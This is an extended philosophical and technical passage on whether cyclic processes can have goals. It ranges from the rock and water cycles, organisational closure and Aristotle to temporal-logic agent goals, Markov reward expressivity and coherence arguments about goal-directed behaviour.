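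Garson answers that rocks on a beach barely interact and so do not form a population that selection could act on. Pierrick Bourrat, another philosopher of biology, objects that selection doesn't need a population. In an example that goes back to Darwin, a drought can kill one of two plants at the edge of a desert and spare the other, even if the plants never compete. Babcock sides with Bourrat and adds that the waves produce a growing variety of rocks, because hard rocks tend to be denser and to end up lower on the beach, where they grind against each other, while soft rocks grind against each other higher up. He compares this to the hypothesis of the mineralogist Robert Hazen and his colleagues that the Earth's mineral species have evolved and become more numerous over geological time.

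Even if we accept all of this, it doesn't give the *rock cycle* a goal. Sorting on a beach and the growing number of minerals are trends in one direction, which already fit the ordinary idea of tending toward something, and neither requires rock to move through a cycle. If anything, the cycle works against the sorting, because a beach that ends up deep underground may melt together with everything around it.

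### What keeps the loop in place?

The main argument against goals in these cycles comes from the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, who distinguish a mere cycle from *organisational closure*. A *constraint* shapes a process without changing much itself while the process lasts, as a pipe shapes the flow of water. Closure exists when each of a system's constraints needs at least one of the others for its production or upkeep, and at least one of the others needs it. Babcock objects that the idea is opaque because Mossio and Bich give no example of how processes and constraints work together as two levels of causation.

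The heart and the arteries, for example, are constraints on the process of blood flow. The heart drives it and the arteries direct it, and neither turns into blood. Heart muscle survives only because arteries bring it oxygen, and artery walls survive only because the heart keeps blood moving. Each constraint therefore helps maintain the other through the process they both shape. For Mossio and Bich, this mutual maintenance gives living things an end of their own, which is the continued existence of the organisation.

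The stages of the water cycle aren't related in this way, because each stage is material for the next. A cloud turns into rain, whereas an artery channels blood and remains afterwards. The whole loop therefore consists of processes. Sunlight, gravity, the cold of the upper air and the basins that hold the seas shape it. The water cycle doesn't produce sunlight or gravity, and both would remain if all the water disappeared. The rock cycle is similar, though it also draws energy from the Earth's internal heat.

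A defender can look for constraints that water does maintain, such as the valleys that rivers carve and that then direct their flow. But flowing water also wears down the slopes that make it flow, which are the constraint a river most depends on. Over tens of millions of years, it can flatten a mountain range unless movements of the Earth's crust raise the land again.

Water vapour is a more promising case. It accounts for about half of the greenhouse effect, without which the average surface temperature would be around −18 °C instead of 15 °C. Vapour thus helps to keep the surface warm enough for evaporation, which replaces the vapour. But this loop between a process and something that shapes it isn't self-sufficient. Climate simulations suggest that if carbon dioxide disappeared from the air, most of the vapour would condense and the Earth would largely freeze. The loop also has only one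 constraint, while closure needs several that depend on one another. It fits Mossio and Bich's description of nonliving structures that may contribute to their own maintenance but would have low internal complexity, would not realise closure and would depend largely on external conditions.

Babcock treats this as a concession, because if a structure without closure can be teleological to some extent, closure isn't what makes something teleological. He is agnostic about whether closed systems have a special kind of teleology, and suspects that closure is more useful for understanding life than for understanding goals.

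Plants bring the water cycle closer to closure than vapour does. In a rainforest, trees take up rain through their roots and return much of it to the air through their leaves, and some of it falls again on the same forest. The trees direct the water that keeps them alive. The ecologist Wilhelm Ripl describes whole landscapes in roughly these terms. In his model, water disperses the sun's energy as it evaporates and condenses, and as a landscape develops, cyclic processes play a growing part while losses fall. He holds that this development is never random or undirected. If closure gives a system a goal, a forest together with its water is a better candidate than the global water cycle, but living things do most of the maintaining. The jar on the windowsill and a lifeless planet with an ocean would have a water cycle but no closure.

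### Does a part have to be maintained by the loop?

Closure is one of several views that tie goals or functions to self-maintenance and therefore exclude rain. Barandiaran and Rama base the norms for a living system's behaviour on the way it maintains itself. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin restricts original functions to systems that constantly replace, repair or reproduce their own parts.

Toepfer rejects McLaughlin's restriction. He describes a system that takes in food, digests it, distributes the nutrients and moves about, so that each activity makes the next possible and movement leads to more food. Even if the parts were artificial and the system never renewed them, he would say that they have functions. In his view, a heart counts as an organ because it secures its own further *activity*, whether or not it also helps to rebuild its own tissue. By this standard, rain may have a function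 too, since it helps to bring about more rain.

Toepfer and McLaughlin disagree about what a loop must do for its parts. Toepfer requires only that it allow each part's activity to continue, while McLaughlin also requires that it renew the parts. Toepfer's artificial animal is a strong case against requiring renewal, since it would be strange if its pump lost its function merely because it was too well made to need replacing. But the animal also has durable parts that do different jobs and channel what passes through them, and it would soon stop if one of them failed. Rain has no such part, so the example may show that renewal is unnecessary without showing that a loop of activities is enough.

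Self-maintenance may be insufficient as well. Garson points out that a panic disorder contributes to its own persistence, as when the fear of another attack helps to bring one on. An account that assigns functions to whatever helps to maintain itself would have to call the disorder functional. Mossio and Bich can reply that a function must contribute to the closure of the whole organism, and that panic attacks don't. This is reasonable, but they must first identify the relevant whole. Someone who draws the boundary around the disorder instead of the patient will still find a loop that maintains itself.

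## Can the goal be an activity and not a state?

Toepfer counts the heart as an organ because its beating secures more beating. On his view, the heart secures an activity, and people often have activities as goals. Someone who goes out dancing wants to dance, not to reach a particular position on the dance floor. If other systems can have such goals too, the lack of a distinctive state in a cycle doesn't rule out a goal.

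### Seeing and building

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle divides processes into movements and activities (his translator W. D. Ross calls the second kind "actualities"). A *movement* is incomplete until it reaches its end. A man who is building a house has not yet built it, and he stops building once he has. An *activity* already contains its end. Someone who is living well has already lived well, and someone who is seeing something has already seen it, though nothing about seeing requires it to stop there.

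Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, argues that Aristotle probably wrote this passage, but not for the part of the *Metaphysics* where editors print it, and that nobody should read the distinction into his other works. So it is risky to treat the distinction as Aristotle's general theory of goals. But Aristotle also says elsewhere that an activity can be an end. In another passage of the *Metaphysics* (in *The Complete Aristotle*), he observes that sight produces nothing beyond seeing, whereas the art of building produces a house. He also mentions cases in which the end is a movement.

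Aristotle, in the *Physics*, also separates being last from being the goal. He first says that if a continuous change has a last stage, that stage is its end, but he then adds that a last stage is an end only if it is the best. He therefore calls it absurd when a poet says of a dead man that he now has the end for which he was born. A clock that runs down has a last stage but not an end in this sense. This doesn't yet show that something can have a goal without having a last stage. Aristotle also says in the *Physics* that the earlier steps of a series are for the sake of its completion, but this applies only to series that have a completion.

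### Why water turns into air

In *On Generation and Corruption*, Aristotle gives a purpose to a process that never finishes. He believed that water turns into air, air into fire and fire back into water. He argued that nature always strives for the better, and that existing is better than not existing. Most things cannot exist forever, so the closest they can come is for new things to keep coming into existence without a break. He thought that only circular motion could continue without a break, and that the elements imitate it by changing into one another. He traced both generation and decay to motion along an "inclined circle", the sun's yearly path.

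Each element also travels toward a place of its own. Aristotle says the elements would have separated long ago if each had reached its place and stayed there, but they remain mixed because they keep changing into one another. So the parts have ordinary destinations, but the whole has a purpose that keeps them from settling there. Babcock's fields did not explain why a raindrop should complete the circuit. Aristotle does explain this, though his explanation depends on a God who arranged things for the best. He also values the cycle because it approximates permanent existence, so he is less committed to endless activity than he first appears.

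In the closing chapter of *On Generation and Corruption*, Aristotle discusses what it takes for something to recur. Clouds require rain and rain requires clouds, but a son requires a father who did not require that son. He distinguishes things that return as the same individual from things that return only as the same kind. The sun itself comes back, whereas the air that forms from water is new air. By this standard, Toepfer's hen and egg form a cycle in kind. Recurrence in kind is enough for an activity, since each of a night watchman's rounds is a new round.

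Aristotle goes on to argue that whatever comes to be in a cycle does so by necessity. Dimas, Falcon and Kelsey (2022) reply in *On Generation and Corruption II 11* that even if solstices recur in a cycle, it doesn't follow that a solstice is always in the process of coming about. The reply seems right, and it distinguishes a cycle from an activity like seeing, which goes on continuously. Even if a cycle were necessary, that wouldn't give it a purpose. Eclipses recur as reliably as solstices, and few people now think eclipses have a purpose.

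### Finishing the boat

In *Midlife*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2017) uses a modern version of the distinction. He calls activities *telic* when they "aim at terminal states, at which they are finished and thus exhausted", and *atelic* when they do not. For example, walking home is telic, while going for a walk is atelic. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, he lists walking as atelic, although Aristotle groups it with building. The two agree if Aristotle meant walking to a destination.

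In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) discusses the emptiness that some people feel in middle age. He describes a scientist who solves one problem after another and comes to see the whole as a mere succession. Her life repeats, but repetition isn't what she wants from it. Part of his remedy, quoted in *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, is to reverse means and ends. One takes up a shared project in order to see friends, instead of seeing friends in order to finish the project.

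This reversal can leave behaviour unchanged for a long time. Suppose two friends spend every Saturday restoring an old boat. An observer can't tell whether they want a finished boat or the time spent restoring it together, but could find out by offering to have the boat finished for them. They will accept if they only want the boat, but if they want the time together, they will either refuse or accept and buy another wreck to restore.

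These definitions are harder to apply to systems without intentions. The Earth passes Aristotle's test because it is orbiting the sun and has orbited it, but a stone in a field passes just as easily, because it is lying there and has lain there. Read literally, Setiya's definition also covers the stone, which aims at no terminal state because it aims at nothing. An atelic goal has to be an aim without an end point, so showing that a process has no end point is not enough without also showing that it has an aim.

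The boat test fails too, because it works only for systems that can respond when something else produces the result. When surgeons implant a pump that takes over much of the work of a failing heart, the heart usually goes on beating. It has no mechanism that would make it stop when something else moves the blood, so its continued beating doesn't show that its goal was to beat rather than to circulate blood.

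A patrol also fits awkwardly into Aristotle's scheme. A watchman halfway through his first round has been patrolling but hasn't yet visited both doors. The patrol has no end point, but it isn't complete at every moment, because it consists of trips that each have a destination.

### Goals for software agents

Programmers have to decide such questions when they write *agents*, programs that choose their own actions to pursue goals. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviews the kinds of goal in use and expresses them in *temporal logic*, a notation for what happens over a sequence of moments. In this notation, ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". Here φ stands for a condition, such as "the door is locked", and a stands for an action.

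| Goal | Formula | When the agent drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve φ | ◇φ | When φ holds, or when the agent believes it can't be reached |
| Perform a | ◇done(a) | When a plan for a has run to completion |
| Restore φ whenever it fails | □(¬φ → ◇φ) | Never, though the agent suspends it while φ holds |

Despite its name, a perform goal is closer to Aristotle's movement than to his activity, because the agent drops it after one complete run, such as playing a sonata once. Only the last goal in the table, a *reactive maintenance goal*, is kept after the agent achieves it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also recognise the stricter goal □φ, under which φ must never fail, but an agent that pursues it has to foresee when φ would fail and prevent it.

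They then propose a definition to cover all of these. A goal represents the *progressions* that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about, where a progression includes both states and the steps between them. In effect, a goal specifies a set of histories. The goal of reaching a particular state is a special case, which specifies all histories in which that state occurs. Under this definition, a goal can be a cycle, or something that many different cycles would satisfy.

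The formula for the reactive maintenance goal is equivalent to □◇φ, "always eventually φ". It requires φ to hold later whenever φ doesn't hold now, and if φ does hold now, it also holds "eventually", because in this logic "eventually" includes the present. The same formula therefore describes both a repairman who relocks a door whenever someone opens it and a clock that passes three o'clock twice a day, although only the repairman is correcting anything.

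### Always eventually at A, and always eventually at B

A patrol between two doors, A and B, needs two such requirements:

□◇A ∧ □◇B

*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) defines the symbols over an endless sequence of states, numbered by step. □p holds at step i if p holds at every step from i onward, and ◇p holds at step i if p holds at some step from i onward. The patrol formula therefore means that at every step, a visit to A and a visit to B still lie ahead.

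Suppose the robot can be at A, at B or at a midpoint M.

1. If it stays at A forever, it never visits B, so the second half of the formula is false.
2. If it stays at B forever, the first half is false.
3. If it stays at M forever, both halves are false.
4. If it visits A and B a thousand times and then parks, the formula is still false, because after it parks at least one of the doors will never have another visit.
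5. If it repeats A, M, B, M forever, the next visit to each door is never more than three steps away, so the formula is true.

No single state satisfies the goal, and a target set of positions doesn't help, because a robot parked at M stays within it too.

One way round this is to include more information in the state. If the robot carries two timers that record how long ago it last visited each door, its manager can require both to stay below one hour. That is an ordinary maintenance goal, and the robot can meet it only by patrolling. It is also more useful than the formula, which puts no limit on the wait between visits. But the timers work because they store part of the robot's history, so the goal still depends on what the robot has done and not only on where it is.

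The formula doesn't require a periodic orbit either. A guard who varies his route and timing so burglars can't predict him satisfies it as well as one who walks the same loop every night. So does a robot that someone locks in a cupboard for a week, provided it later resumes its rounds. No finite record, however long, can show that the goal has been met. The goal is never complete at any moment, unlike seeing, which is complete at every moment.

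One can also express the patrol as two achievement goals that take turns. Whenever the robot is at A, it must eventually reach B, and whenever it is at B, it must eventually reach A. Exactly the same histories satisfy both versions, provided the robot reaches one of the doors at least once. Dastani and colleagues similarly implement several complicated goals by translating them into simple goals to achieve or maintain something. In one of their examples, an agent must stop booking travel each time the money runs out, until someone approves a new budget. The agent suspends this goal between episodes but never drops it. Because the two versions of the patrol are equivalent, one would have to look at the robot's program, and not just its visits, to tell whether it has one endless goal or two goals that it keeps readopting.

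### An arm that gets bored

*When the goal is to generate a series of activities* describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to follow one object for a while, then leave it and find another. The arm has two joints and moves in a plane, where three objects drift slowly within its reach.

A quantity U is zero when the hand is on any object and rises toward 17 as the hand moves away from all of them. The arm moves as if it were sliding downhill on U, so objects attract it. A second quantity, f, acts as friction when it is negative and feeds energy into the arm when it is positive. In the version that the paper examines most closely, the rules for f are:

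f = f₀e^(−μU)

τf₀′ = E − U

Here E is 0.85, which is 5% of the maximum of U, and τ is 1.2. The constant μ makes f negligible far from the objects. While the hand stays near an object, U is below E, so f₀ slowly rises. When f₀ becomes positive, the arm gains energy and eventually swings away. The paper describes the arm as getting "bored", which is just f₀ rising above zero. Once U is above E, f₀ drops quickly, friction returns and the arm settles near an object again.

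With a single fixed object, these rules produce the limit cycle that revisits the arm's two resting postures. With three moving objects, there is no fixed order and the search phases are chaotic, but long-run averages, such as how often the hand is at a given distance from an object, stay steady. The paper turns this into a *stationarity principle*. An animal that has to eat, rest and socialise can't add these up into one quantity to maximise, but it can have the goal of keeping the long-run statistics of its activities steady, which is neither a state nor an orbit.

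The arm can leave an object, but it usually returns to the same one. It spent 44% of its time following an object, and the next object it approached was a different one only 17% of the time. Picking one of the three at random would have given 67%. Two other versions of the rules did worse, at 14% and 7%. This is probably because f₀ doesn't record which object the arm has just left. Reverdy and Koditschek's controller avoids this problem by keeping a separate urgency for each place.

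The equations also fit a description of the arm that doesn't mention a series of activities. On the limit cycle, f₀ must return to its starting value after each turn, so the average of U over a turn is exactly 0.85. The rules also counteract departures from this average. If someone holds the hand where U is 10 for one unit of time, f₀ falls by about 7.6, and it then takes nearly 11 units of time close to an object to recover. One could therefore say that the arm's goal is to keep the average of U at 0.85, and that it does so by moving to and fro. Since the equations fit both descriptions, we prefer to call the series of activities its goal because the designers said that was what they wanted.

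### What a system does and what it is trying to do

A planet on an elongated orbit satisfies the condition "always eventually nearest the sun, and always eventually farthest from it", although nobody designed it to. If a system has no designer, something else has to make its activity a goal rather than just what the system does.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a goal as a mental attitude. They say a specification of behaviour becomes a goal when the agent pursues it and can use it in making decisions. They contrast this with a program made up only of fixed plans, whose goals would only specify how it should behave. This distinction is sensible for programs that store their goals explicitly, but it doesn't help with a heart, which stores no goals.

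Trivial goals are harder to rule out when the goal may be an activity than when it must be a state. A thermostat set to 20 °C falls short of its goal when the room is colder. But every system is always doing something, so if a goal may be an activity, one can call whatever the system is doing its goal and count it as a complete success. For example, one could say that a planet's goal is to follow whatever path it follows, which it can't fail to do. To avoid this, one must specify the activity independently of the system's actual behaviour, and the system must be able to fail at it.

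Nagel's approach can supply part of what is missing if we replace his goal state G with a pattern of activity. When a crate blocks an aisle, the robot preserves its pattern of visits by taking another aisle to the same door. A planet pushed onto a new orbit makes no such adjustment. We can also use this test to tell which of two things a system does at once is its goal. A heart pumps and makes a noise, but if someone muffles the noise, the heart doesn't beat harder to compensate.

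The dripping tap also passes, so the equilibrium problem applies to activities as well as states. Allowing a goal to be an activity removes one objection to saying that a cyclic system has a goal, namely that none of its states stands out, but it doesn't give a reason to say that the system has one.

Aristotle's remark about the poet suggests looking for a reason in value, as Bedau did. But when a natural cycle benefits something, the benefit usually comes from the cycle's effects. For example, an animal needs its blood to circulate, and a pump that didn't beat would serve it just as well. Nor can a pacemaker want to beat for its own sake, as a dancer can want to dance, because it can't want anything.

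Living, one of Aristotle's own examples, is probably the most convincing activity that could be a goal without anyone having designed or intended it. An organism can fail at living, and it constantly adjusts to stay alive. Continuing to live is usually good for an organism, if anything is, and the last stage of life is plainly not what living was for. Someone who prefers to define goals as states could reply that the organism is only keeping its temperature, water and so on within certain ranges. But a body in a deep freezer can also stay within a narrow range of states for years, much like the robot parked between its two doors.

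## Can a preference ordering or a reward function favour a cycle?

So far, this report has treated a goal as something that a state or history either meets or doesn't. But many goals come in degrees. A sprinter wants to run faster, for example, and no particular time would satisfy her for good. The Principia Cybernetica Web entry covers such goals by allowing a gradient of preference over states. One can make this idea exact with an *ordering*, which ranks states from worse to better, or with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step a system takes. The choice between them matters a great deal for cycles.

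### A direction without a destination

Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires a target set. In the comments under his essay, a reader asked about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. She tries to go faster whatever her speed, so no set of states is her target. The reader suggested defining an optimizing system as one that increases some *utility function*, which gives each state a number. Flint accepted that target sets can't describe a goal that has a direction but no endpoint. But he worried that every system would count as optimizing under the alternative definition, because one can always invent an ordering in which a system moves to higher-ranked states.

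*Order-theoretic optimization*, a companion page to *Defining optimization*, adopts the reader's approach. An ordering must rank one of any two different states above the other. It must also be *transitive*: if b is above a, and c is above b, then c is above a. Moments of time are ordered too, so one can check whether the state moves up the ordering as time passes. The system itself doesn't need to prefer anything, so a ball rolling down a hill is optimizing on this definition.

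If a system goes through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and then returns to s₁, a function f that gives each state a number can't increase at every step.

1. If f rises at every step, then f(s₁) < f(s₂) < … < f(sₙ) < f(s₁).
2. By transitivity, f(s₁) < f(s₁).
3. No number is less than itself, so f does not rise at every step.

The proof uses only the order of the numbers, so it holds for any ordering of states. If f never falls during a cycle, it must have the same value at every state in the cycle. The page's definition doesn't allow different states to tie, so the system must move down the ranking at least once per cycle. For example, a traffic light that runs from green to amber to red and back to green moves up twice and down once if red ranks highest and green lowest. With the opposite ranking, it moves up once and down twice.

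Describing the light as optimizing for redness during part of each cycle explains very little about it, because it undoes each move toward red a minute later. *Defining optimization* does allow something like this description. In discussing *ergodic* systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over all the available states, it suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

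Another solution is to add a lap counter to the state. The state then never repeats, and the lap count rises with every circuit, so a preference ordering can favour more laps. But by the same reasoning, adding a stone's age to its state would give the stone a goal of getting older.

### How much of a system an ordering can describe

A theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley locates the difficulty exactly. It applies to *flows*, in which the state moves continuously under a fixed rule without chance, on a *compact* space, which is roughly one that is bounded and includes its own edges. The theorem divides every such flow into two parts. In the *chain-recurrent* part, a system can return to where it started if we allow it occasional jumps, however small we require them to be. Some function of the state steadily decreases over time in the rest of the flow and is constant on each separate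 piece of the chain-recurrent part. Reversing the function's sign gives an ordering that the system climbs whenever it is outside the chain-recurrent part.

The first oscillator from the comparison of two cycles, with r′ = r(1 − r²) and θ′ = 1, makes a good illustration. Let

F = −(r² − 1)²

Along any path of the oscillator, F changes at the rate 4r²(1 − r²)², which is positive everywhere except at the centre and on the circle of radius 1. So from almost any starting state, F rises as the system approaches the circle. F has its highest value, zero, everywhere on the circle, so all the states of the limit cycle rank equally, above every other state.

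No such function exists for the frictionless oscillator. A series of tiny outward jumps takes it from one circle to the next, and inward jumps bring it back, so the whole region is recurrent and the function has to be constant. The theorem therefore separates limit cycles from neutral ones, as the attractor view did. A cycle that repels its neighbours is also recurrent, so recurrence alone doesn't show attraction, but the function ranks such a cycle below the states around it.

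The traveller who always goes faster does not contradict the theorem, because a range of speeds without an upper limit isn't compact. In a compact space, a system that climbs forever must get close to some recurrent set, which is a kind of destination.

Conley's theorem also supports Flint's worry. For every flow on a compact space, some function increases along the flow wherever it isn't recurrent. This includes the flow of a marble in a bowl, so the existence of such a function doesn't distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

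A preference ordering can favour a cycle by ranking all its states equally and above all other states. This is enough for the oscillator, whose rules don't allow it to stop on the circle, but not for a system that can choose to stop.

### A robot on a ring

Suppose a robot lives on a ring of three places, A, B and C, in clockwise order. At each step it can stay put or move one place clockwise or anticlockwise. The table gives the average reward per step for three ways of behaving, under five different reward functions.

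| Reward function | Stay at A | Go round clockwise | Shuttle between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 at A, 3 at B, 0 at C | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 at every place | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 for each clockwise move | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 for each arrival at A from elsewhere | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| The same, minus 1 for each departure from A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the reward depends only on the place. Let the three rewards be a, b and c, with a the largest. Going round earns an average of (a + b + c)/3 per step, which can't exceed the a per step earned by staying at the best place. The two are equal only if all three rewards are the same, and then the robot earns just as much by standing still or wandering at random, so the reward permits the cycle without favouring it.

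In the third row, the reward depends on the move. If the robot follows a fixed rule for each place, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules, and only "clockwise everywhere" averages 1. The others end in standing still, shuttling between two places or circling anticlockwise, and average 0 or 0.5. A robot that idled for a week and then started circling would also average 1 in the long run. To penalise such delays, researchers usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, steady clockwise motion earns a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Any step that isn't clockwise removes its term from that sum, so the cycle is the unique best policy.

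In the last two rows, someone wants the robot to be at A and rewards progress towards it. If arriving at A earns a point and leaving loses none, the robot does best by leaving and returning repeatedly. Subtracting a point for each departure removes that incentive. The reward for a move is then the value of the new place minus the value of the old one, and these differences always add up to zero over a full circuit. This is the no-increase proof restated in terms of sums. The clockwise reward adds up to 3 per circuit, so no way of valuing the places could produce it.

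As with the patrol timers, we can add the missing information to the state. If the state records the robot's last move as well as its place, a reward for states can favour the cycle by rewarding those in which the robot has just moved clockwise. Whether a cycle can be a state-based goal therefore depends partly on whether motion counts as part of the state.

### Loops that a Markov reward can't single out

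The rewards in the table all come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They are *Markov* rewards, which means that each one can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such rewards.

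The hypothesis holds for simple loops. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct a reward function for any behaviour in which the agent always does the same thing in the same state. The desired action gets a reward of +1 and every other action gets −1. Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the same result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* and remark that it makes the problem rather trivial.

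The watchman's round is harder to favour with a reward function. The robot that visits A, M, B and M in turn has to leave the midpoint M for B if it came from A, and for A if it came from B. Suppose that shuttling between A and M earns x per step on average, and that shuttling between M and B earns y. A full patrol consists of one shuttle of each kind, so it earns (x + y)/2 per step. This is less than the larger of x and y unless x = y, in which case the robot would earn just as much by repeating either shuttle forever. So no Markov reward over these three positions makes the patrol the only optimal policy.

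Adding a little memory to the reward function solves this problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of specifying goals, including *reward machines*, which have internal states and give rewards that depend on how those states change. The patrol needs only two internal states, "last at A" and "last at B". If the machine gives a reward of 1 whenever it switches between them, the patrol averages 0.5 per step, while a robot that stays at one door gets nothing after its first visit.

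*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

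A similar case arises on the ring when the task is to go round in either direction. The clockwise circuit uses three moves and the anticlockwise circuit uses the other three. The three possible shuttles, between A and B, B and C, and C and A, use the same six moves in different pairs, so the average reward per move over the three shuttles equals the average over the two circuits. At least one shuttle therefore has an average reward at least as high as that of the less rewarding circuit, whatever rewards we assign to the moves. For example, a reward of 1 for every move makes both circuits optimal, but also shuttling.

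In nearly every setting they tested, Abel and colleagues found sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward could express. They drew 200 random sets for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Markov reward failed more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with policies outside the set that differ from one of them in a single action. The user must know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments but not by one reward that works in both.

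This result counts against the reward hypothesis only if reward has to capture the goal itself. An engineer who wants a robot to circle, and doesn't mind which way, can reward clockwise moves. The robot will then do something acceptable, although the reward function doesn't match what the engineer wants. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as a way to convey a task, rather than as an account of what a task is.

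Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best ones. They do so because a learner in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so its choice among the others matters. By this standard, if an agent has several rewards to balance, a single Markov reward can represent only objectives that are a fixed weighted sum of them. It generally can't represent the objective of maximizing whichever of two rewards is lower. A watchman whose two rewards count visits to the two doors could reasonably have that objective, since he would then attend to the neglected door.

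They also consider *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could have done. Their example is an instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting state. Markov rewards typically can't express this either. A robot that circles or stands still obeys the instruction, but one that goes through a one-way door does not. Someone who admires a cycle because it keeps every option open may have a goal of this kind, which doesn't require going round.

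Other researchers have looked for the general conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) aims to state these conditions completely. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises them as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four classic axioms for rational choice between gambles, plus a fifth. It concludes that reward can't represent goals involving incomparable or incommensurable things. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* identifies an additivity axiom as the extra requirement for ordinary sums of reward. Roughly, the value of a sequence must be the sum of the values of its steps. The patrol violates this axiom if the state records only position, because a visit to A is worth more when the last visit was to B.

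### Circular preferences and a liking for going round

Transitivity is one of the four classic axioms, so none of these rewards can represent cyclic preferences. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses a standard example. Someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, which leaves her $150 poorer. If she made the trip because she prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley, then she is what economists call a *money pump*, and anyone who sells her tickets can take all her money.

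But if she enjoys the drive, she wasn't exploited, because she paid $150 for a round trip and got one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a similar example in which an airline boasts to a passenger that it has money-pumped him. He isn't worried, because he wanted the journey.

The two people behave identically while travelling, but we can distinguish them by offering swaps that involve no travel. Suppose each is still at home, has to spend next month in one of the three cities, and has a booking in San Francisco. Someone with circular preferences will pay $50 to change the booking to San Jose, another $50 to change it to Berkeley, and another $50 to change it back to San Francisco. Someone who likes going round the cities will refuse, because changing the booking doesn't take them anywhere.

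The clockwise robot resembles the second person. Its reward is consistent even though it moves in a cycle, so cyclic behaviour is not evidence of circular preferences. If each move uses fuel worth 0.4, the robot still gains 0.6 per move, and if the fuel is worth more than 1, it does better to stand still. Circular preferences over the three places would require each place to rank above the one before it, all the way round, which the no-increase proof rules out.

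*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* argues that no theorem about consistent choice requires rational agents to care only about where they end up, and gives examples of sensible preferences over whole histories. An author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. A musician may want to play an entire song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. In both cases, the final state might not contain enough information to show whether the person succeeded.

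The essay adds that nobody really comes back to the same state. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories, so strictly speaking she never chose between the same options twice. If so, no series of choices can ever prove that her preferences are circular. In ordinary life we ignore such differences, and we can reasonably call a person inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting it a second later. But then the charge of inconsistency depends on our judgment about which differences matter. (The essay's author later lost confidence in its two definitions of coherence, while standing by the broad argument.)

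### Every behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that preferences over histories can fit any behaviour. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives the value 1 to each action the system would actually take after a given history, and 0 to every other action. The system then maximizes this function perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound, but holds that Shah overlooks an important connection between consistency and goals.

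Shah wanted to show that the mathematics of rational choice alone doesn't imply that a highly intelligent machine will pursue goals. His argument applies just as well to planets and clocks, and a stone on the three-place ring maximizes a reward for staying put. The reward doesn't need to depend on the system's history. A reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other fits any behaviour that doesn't depend on memory, so a clockwork toy that runs clockwise round the ring maximizes the same reward as the robot.

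One response is to value only the final state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that some policies then reveal inconsistent preferences. Suppose the ring robot's run ends after 30 moves and only its last position counts. If it always moves clockwise, it ends where it began. Starting from A, it finishes at A when it could have finished at B, and starting from B, it finishes at B when it could have finished at A. Its policy is therefore optimal only if A, B and C are equally good. This restriction makes the theory testable, but it excludes goals like patrolling, where the last position isn't what counts. Preferences over histories were supposed to allow those goals.

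AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacks. Consistency may not logically imply goals, but agents do better by their own standards if they make their preferences consistent, so they are under pressure to change. This pressure seems real for circular preferences, which lose money, but it doesn't apply to a preference for moving in a cycle. Training that scores only the final result and penalises fuel use will weed out robots that circle, whereas training for a night patrol will weed out robots that stop.

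Other replies restrict which functions count, usually starting with a requirement that the function be simple. Shah's function for a twitching robot has to list every twitch, while "1 for each clockwise move" takes one line. Requiring simplicity excludes gerrymandered functions, but it still admits some that fit any physical system. In the discussion under Flint's essay, one reader proposed that a utility function has to be simple in the same way that a target set has to be small. Flint answered that the simplest function is a constant, which every system maximizes whatever it does. Another reader gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock outside the box, nothing else happens, and a constant function describes this perfectly. Flint also pointed out that utility proportional to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder and another fairly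 simple function, would make every physical system an optimizing system.

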